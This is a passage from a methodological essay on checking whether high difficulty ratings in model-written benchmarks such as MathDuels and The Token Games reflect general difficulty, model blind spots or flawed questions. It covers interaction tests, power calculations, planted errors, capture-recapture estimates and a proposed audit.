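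The existing data could settle this. For each author, one can compare how often outside solvers fail on the puzzles the opponent failed and on the puzzles it solved, adjusting for the opponent's strength. If they fail more often on the puzzles the opponent failed, the difficulty of individual puzzles carries over to other solvers; otherwise, only the author's average difficulty does.

The three solvers were also connected to the pool. Grok 4 Fast competed in the duels, and the developers of the other two had models in the pool. If all these models share a weakness, the outside solvers will fail the same puzzles as the pool, and the puzzles will wrongly appear hard in general. An outside solver's failure is therefore weaker evidence than its success. Researchers could choose outside solvers that resemble the pool as little as possible, perhaps using the compression measure that Tieman and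 Markou tested. For Python puzzles, they could also add constraint-solving software, which searches for an input that meets a list of conditions and has different weaknesses from a language model.

### Does one author's work trouble some solvers more?

A narrower blind spot should leave a trace in the results. If a solver is bad at elliptic curves, it will do worse on GPT-5.5's questions than its overall strength predicts. To look for such patterns, researchers can add a term to the formula for the chance of success:

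P(success) = σ(β − α − δ + γ)

As before, β is the solver's strength, α the author's strength and δ the question's residual. The new term γ has a separate value for each author-solver pair. γ is positive if the solver does better on that author's questions than the two strengths predict, and negative if the solver does worse. If every γ is zero, there is no sign that particular solvers have trouble with particular authors, which fits general difficulty. Values far from zero point to blind spots or private strengths.

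Psychometricians call the equivalent effect in exams differential item functioning, or DIF. A question shows DIF if people of equal ability have different chances of answering it correctly depending on which group they belong to. For example, a probability question about cricket may be harder for students who don't know the rules. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) applies the idea to HarmBench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests. Closed models passed 77.6% of its items on average, and open-weight models passed 50.7%. An item would show DIF if a closed and an open-weight model with the same overall refusal ability had different chances of passing it. The gap in averages doesn't establish this, since the closed models may simply be better at refusing.

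The published results of The Token Games contain a clear interaction of this kind:

| Outside solver | Gemini 3 Flash's puzzles | Claude Opus 4.8's puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 90% solved | 75% solved |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 75% solved | 76% solved |

Nano leads Qwen by 1.13 logits on Gemini 3 Flash's puzzles and trails it by 0.09 on Claude Opus 4.8's. These gaps differ by 1.2 logits, nearly five times the standard error, which is too large to be luck even though this example was picked from many comparisons. Qwen may be weak at bit manipulation, which Gemini 3 Flash used in four fifths of its puzzles. Whatever the reason, solver-specific quirks clearly affect the results, and the high correlations between author averages conceal them.

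Henniger and Poesia tested one kind of interaction directly by asking whether a solver does better on puzzles written by a model from its own laboratory, after allowing for both models' strengths. The odds of success were 1.03 times as high on those puzzles, which adds about half a percentage point to the success rate. They shuffled the laboratory labels among the models to see how often chance would produce an effect this large, and got a *p*-value of 0.87.

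This is good evidence against a large advantage, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one. If the shuffled results follow roughly a bell curve, the *p*-value implies a standard error of about 0.18 logits. The true odds could then be from 0.7 to 1.5 times as high, a difference of up to about 6 percentage points in either direction. The test also covers only blind spots shared by models from the same laboratory, so it doesn't cover Nano's advantage over Qwen on Gemini 3 Flash's puzzles, where neither model comes from Gemini's laboratory. The result doesn't conflict with the self-bias that Yuan and colleagues measured, because in their experiments a model answered its own questions.

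No interaction test can detect a blind spot that all the solvers share. If every solver fails a kind of question, the failures raise its fitted difficulty and γ stays at zero.

### How many questions an interaction test needs

The smallest interaction test compares two solvers on questions from two authors, which gives four cells, as in the table above. If each cell contains *n* attempts and success is close to 50%, each cell's log odds have a variance of 4/*n*. The four variances add up to 16/*n*, so the standard error of the interaction is 4/√*n*.

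To detect an effect with 80% power, meaning in four out of five experiments, at the usual 5% significance level, the effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors. The standard error is larger when solvers nearly always succeed, because each cell then contains few failures:

| Questions per cell | Smallest detectable effect at 50% success | At 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.0 logits | 3.4 logits |
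| 44 | 1.7 logits | 2.8 logits |
| 100 | 1.1 logits | 1.9 logits |
| 500 | 0.5 logits | 0.8 logits |

Critique-Resilient Benchmarking has at most 44 questions per author, so even in the best case this test would usually miss effects smaller than 1.7 logits. An effect of 1.7 logits would raise a solver's chance of success from 50% to 85%. MathDuels has 30 problems per author. In The Token Games, each solver faced 42 puzzles by each author, of which about 30 were valid on average.

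For comparison, *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) measured how much a question's difficulty changes when models get it in a language other than English. The average shift was 1.14 logits on MGSM, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and 1.50 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Detecting effects of those sizes would take roughly 100 and 60 questions per cell, respectively. Interactions between authors and solvers are probably smaller, because a solver may find some of an author's questions unusually easy and others unusually hard, and these differences partly cancel out in the average.

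Grouping models by developer helps. The Token Games has five OpenAI and five Anthropic entries, counting versions at low reasoning effort separately. If each pair of author and solver contributes 30 valid puzzles, each of the four combinations of author's developer and solver's developer contains 600 to 750 puzzles, enough to detect an effect of about half a logit. But grouping only reveals weaknesses that a developer's models share.

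Researchers can also run a single test of whether the γ values vary more than chance would explain, instead of testing whether each one differs from zero. Eight models form 56 pairs of author and solver, so separate tests at the 5% level would produce about three false alarms. For eight models with 44 questions each and success rates near 50%, the single test could detect a standard deviation of about 0.25 logits. The actual results of Critique-Resilient Benchmarking are much less informative, because its strong solvers rarely fail.

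Tests of single questions need many more models. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, OpenAI (21 models) and Anthropic (11) were the only named developers with enough models for a stable comparison. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) guards well against chance findings by estimating how much each question favours each model family separately in two halves of the data, then checking whether the same questions stand out in both. Two unrelated lists of the top 20% of questions would overlap by about 20%, so a much larger overlap is evidence of a real effect.

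If researchers don't know which models share a weakness, they can infer the groups from the data. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) places 1,348 models and the questions of BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, on a common map. The closer a model is to a question, the more likely it is to answer correctly, after allowing for the model's overall strength and the question's difficulty. Such a map could reveal groups of models with a shared weakness, but eight to nineteen models are too few to produce a reliable map.

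The same paper shows that models with nearly equal total scores can have different strengths. Two 70-billion-parameter models, OpenBuddy and Smaug, differ by only seven correct answers out of 5,761, but one is better at putting adjectives in the right order and the other is better at a logic task with three objects.

### Refitting without a model or a family

Another check is to remove one model, refit the ratings and see which questions change difficulty. Removing a whole family of models reveals more, since its members may fail on the same questions. The researchers have to put the old and new difficulties on a common scale before comparing them, because removing a model can move the zero point.

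If 9 of 18 equally strong solvers fail a question, its difficulty equals their strength. If the nine include all five of one company's models, removing that company leaves four failures among 13 solvers and lowers the difficulty by 0.8 logits. If the failures were spread evenly across companies, removing one company would hardly change the difficulty. A large drop therefore suggests a family blind spot, while a stable rating fits general difficulty or a blind spot that all the families share.

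Some large drops will still be due to luck. If nine failures fall at random among 18 solvers, five particular solvers will all fail 1.5% of the time, or on four or five questions out of 300. Having the removed family try those questions again would show which failures persist.

Another test is to remove one author's puzzles and rank the solvers again. This shows whether the ranking depends on the subjects that author wrote about most. If a solver falls several places without GPT-5.5's puzzles, its rating depended heavily on cryptography, the subject GPT-5.5 favoured.

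Removing a critic is harder. In Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, a question that only that critic defeated would return to the pool, but no solver has attempted it. The researchers would need a record of which critic raised each successful objection, and would then need to run the solvers on the readmitted questions.

Sun and colleagues' refits, which left out one solver at a time, are the best existing example, although they used benchmarks whose authors weren't competing. The published checks on the model-written benchmarks mostly test other things. Henniger and Poesia ran three complete tournaments with the same models, and the rankings correlated at 0.95. This shows that luck had little effect on the rankings, but the models presumably had the same blind spots each time.

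Marro and colleagues replaced the human judges with each of their eight models in turn and refit the ratings. The new rankings of solvers correlated with the original at 0.98 or higher. But the human judges had decided only about 2% of the results used in the fit, so even bad replacements could hardly have changed the ranking.

### Questions that people wrote

Human-written questions offer a comparison that doesn't depend on which subjects models tend to write about. Marro and colleagues compared their solver ratings with scores on three mathematics contests from 2025 and found Spearman correlations of 0.82 to 0.85.

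This is weaker support than it appears, because the eight models fall into two groups. On the AIME, the four frontier models scored between 89% and 96%, and the other four between 6% and 20%. A ranking that put the frontier group first and ordered the models within each group at random would still correlate with the contest results at 0.76 on average. The benchmark clearly separates strong models from weak ones, but the correlations are little evidence that it ranks models correctly within either group.

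The Token Games has a more varied pool. Henniger and Poesia report correlations with five benchmarks, ranging from 0.69 for Humanity's Last Exam to 0.84 for ARC-AGI-2, a test with visual puzzles. The other three, which cover science, programming and text adventures, are in between. When they left out one model at a time, no correlation fell below 0.61, so no single model accounts for the results.

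Their table shows that only ten of the 15 correlations they tested survive the strict Bonferroni correction for multiple tests, although they say that all 15 do. The 15 include separate ratings for authors and solvers. All of them survive a milder correction, so the general agreement is still convincing.

These results support the solver rankings much more than the question difficulties, because the comparison is between lists of models and doesn't use the difficulty of any puzzle. Even if half of the hardest puzzles owed their ratings to a shared blind spot, the ranking could match Humanity's Last Exam just as well, as long as stronger models still solved more of the other puzzles.

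To test the difficulty ratings, researchers could add human-written questions to the same fit, so that both kinds of question share one scale. They could then estimate an outside model's strength from the human-written questions alone and predict its score on the model-written ones. If the model's strength is 1.0, it should solve about half of the questions rated 1.0. If it solves 75%, those questions are about 1.1 logits easier for it than their ratings imply. If several outside models from different companies exceeded their predicted scores by the same amount, that would suggest a blind spot in the pool. If the predictions hold, the difficulty probably carries over to models outside the pool.

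The human-written questions should cover the same topics as the pool, or a model's strength in one field could look like a blind spot in the pool. They should also be new, because a model that has already seen them will seem stronger than it is, and its comparatively poor results on the other questions could then hide a blind spot.

### Planting errors at the gate

The checks so far mostly assume that the question is sound and its answer correct. To find out how often the gate lets mistakes through, researchers can take questions with verified answers and change a sign in the solution, delete a necessary condition or add a second possible reading. They then submit these alongside intact questions without telling the critics which are which.

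The gate's catch rate is the share of defective questions it rejects, and its false-rejection rate is the share of intact ones it rejects. A high catch rate on hard questions makes it less likely that high ratings come from mistakes that the author and critics share. But it doesn't help distinguish general difficulty from a blind spot, because a sound question can still fall in a blind spot.

The researchers would need many planted errors to show that a gate is very good. If critics catch all of 60 planted errors, they could still be missing up to 5% of errors in general. To show with 95% confidence that critics reach the 99.4% catch rate needed in the three-level example, the critics would have to catch all of about 500 planted errors.

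Planted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones, since whoever plants them picks mistakes they understand. Mistakes that models have made would be more realistic. For example, researchers could find human-written questions on which several models gave the same wrong answer, and submit that answer with a model's argument for it.

In MathDuels, the planted problems would have to go to the solvers first, because the verifier receives only disputed problems. The Token Games runs the code, so it doesn't need this test for wrong answers.

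### Looking again at accepted and rejected questions

Later models can also re-examine the questions. Marro and colleagues suggest running stronger critics on the existing questions and updating the fit with the new outcomes. This could identify defective questions that the gate accepted. It would be useful to recheck the rejected questions too, because any sound ones would show what the gate has removed from the top of the difficulty scale.

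If a later model solves a hard question and no critic can fault the solution, the question is probably sound. This doesn't show whether the question's rating reflects general difficulty, because a stronger model should solve both generally hard questions and ones that hit a blind spot in earlier models. To distinguish the two, one has to compare the later model's success rate with the rate its strength predicts. Later models may also have inherited the blind spot or trained on the published questions.

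Human experts are less likely to share the models' mistakes, but they are slow, so they can check only a sample. They should draw it at random from the highest-rated questions instead of checking only those that look suspicious. If they find nothing wrong with 30 questions, up to about 10% of the highest-rated questions could still be faulty.

Some answers can be checked without an expert. For example, a program can verify the answer of 98 to Kimi K2.5's problem about subsets of the numbers 1 to 12 by checking all 4,096 subsets. For other questions, a formal proof in a language like Lean would settle whether the answer follows from the question as formalised. Marro and colleagues point out that many tasks are hard to formalise, and that the formal version may not match the original question's meaning. A proof also doesn't show how hard the question was.

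### Estimating what every critic missed

Capture-recapture can estimate how many defects nobody has found. Ecologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing some, then counting how many fish in a second catch are marked.

Say that two critics examine the same questions independently. One finds 30 real defects and the other finds 24, of which 18 are the same. The second critic found 18 of the first one's 30, or 60%. If it finds 60% of all defects, its 24 imply a total of

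30 × 24 / 18 = 40

Together the critics found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36, so about four remain. With numbers this small, the total could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to about 45.

The calculation assumes that each critic is equally likely to find a defect whether or not the other critic found it. Critics with a common blind spot violate this assumption. If there are another 20 defects that neither can detect, the counts stay at 30, 24 and 18 and the estimate stays at 40, although the true total is 60. Critics with different specialities make the estimate too high, because their lists overlap less. This happens if, for example, one mostly finds algebra mistakes and the other mostly finds missing conditions.

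A low estimate from two similar models is therefore not reassuring. It is more reassuring if one critic is a human expert or a model that makes different mistakes. A high estimate suggests that faulty questions may account for some of the high ratings. Either way, the estimate doesn't identify the faulty questions or distinguish general difficulty from a solver's blind spot.

Applying the method to Critique-Resilient Benchmarking would require every critic to examine every question and list all the defects it finds, even after another critic's objection has eliminated the question. Someone would also have to decide which objections concern the same defect.

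### Asking which question is harder

A rating can also come from judgment instead of failed attempts. In *Estimating Problem Difficulty Without Ground Truth Using Large Language Model Comparisons*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro two problems at a time and asked which was harder, telling them not to solve either. The researchers treated each comparison as a match between the two problems and used the Bradley-Terry formula to calculate difficulties.

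On 1,876 algebra problems from Omni-Math, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics, the results had a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with human difficulty labels, though some of these labels came from GPT-4o, which had human ratings as examples. This took about 36 comparisons per problem, or 33,768 in total, while comparing every pair would take 1.76 million.

In a benchmark written by models, the interesting questions are those where judged difficulty and results disagree. If models judge a question easy but the pool kept failing it, the question may hit a blind spot, or its reference answer may be wrong. If models judge a question hard and the pool kept failing it, the question is somewhat more likely to be generally difficult.

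Judgments of difficulty can't settle this, because a question may be harder than it looks. Xu and colleagues say that the difficulty of GPT-5.2's topology problem in MathDuels is obvious, while that of its problem about colouring a twelve-sided figure is hidden. A judge that goes by appearances would probably rank the two in the wrong order. Ballon and colleagues also found that the problems a model answered incorrectly weren't necessarily the ones it judged hardest. o3 and Gemini agreed closely, but the same features may mislead both.

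### An audit for a few thousand dollars

No published study has combined these checks. For a benchmark such as MathDuels, a combined audit could work as follows:

1. Choose 60 of the highest-rated questions and 60 others at random. To avoid picking questions that only seemed hard by luck, use half of the solvers' results to choose them and the other half to calculate their difficulty.
2. Add 60 new human-written questions on the same topics, and have the pool's solvers answer these once to put them on the same scale.
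3. Give all 180 questions to six outside models from at least three companies, with five attempts each.
4. Ask two models to compare the difficulty of the 120 benchmark questions.
5. Submit 20 defective questions and 20 intact ones to the gate.
6. Have experts check 20 randomly chosen high-rated questions and 20 rejected ones.

The third step requires 5,400 attempts. Calls in The Token Games cost 11 cents on average, and calls to GPT-5.4 cost 34 cents. At those prices, this step would cost between about $600 and $1,900, though long mathematical solutions could cost more. At two hours per question, the experts would need 80 hours, slightly less than the human work in Critique-Resilient Benchmarking.

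With 60 high-rated questions, the smallest gap the audit could detect between the outsiders' predicted and actual success rates is about 18 percentage points, or somewhat more because the prediction is also uncertain, so it would catch only large blind spots. The 20 planted defects are only enough to expose a bad gate, since critics that catch all 20 could still miss about one defect in seven overall.

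The four reasons for a high rating should produce different results:

| Check | General difficulty | Blind spot of the pool | Private strength of the author | Mistake shared by author and critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside models, compared with their strength on human-written questions | Succeed about as often as predicted | Succeed more often than predicted | Succeed almost every time if they know the method, and rarely otherwise | Often agree on an answer that the system marks wrong |
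| The same attempts, grouped by author and company | No pattern | Models related to the pool fail more often | One author's questions stand out | Models related to the author match its wrong answer more often |
| Pairwise judgments | Usually judged hard | Often judged easier than the rating suggests | Could go either way | Could go either way |
| Experts | Sound, with no easy solution | Sound, often with a simple solution | Sound, and easy with the right method | Find the defect |
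| Planted defects | No direct evidence | No direct evidence | No direct evidence | More likely if the gate misses many |

Some questions will fit more than one column. If outside models fail a question as often as predicted but experts find a two-line solution, those models may share the pool's blind spot. The researchers could then give them a one-sentence hint naming the method. If their success rate rises from 10% to 90%, while similar hints for other hard questions help only a little, the models were probably missing that one idea.
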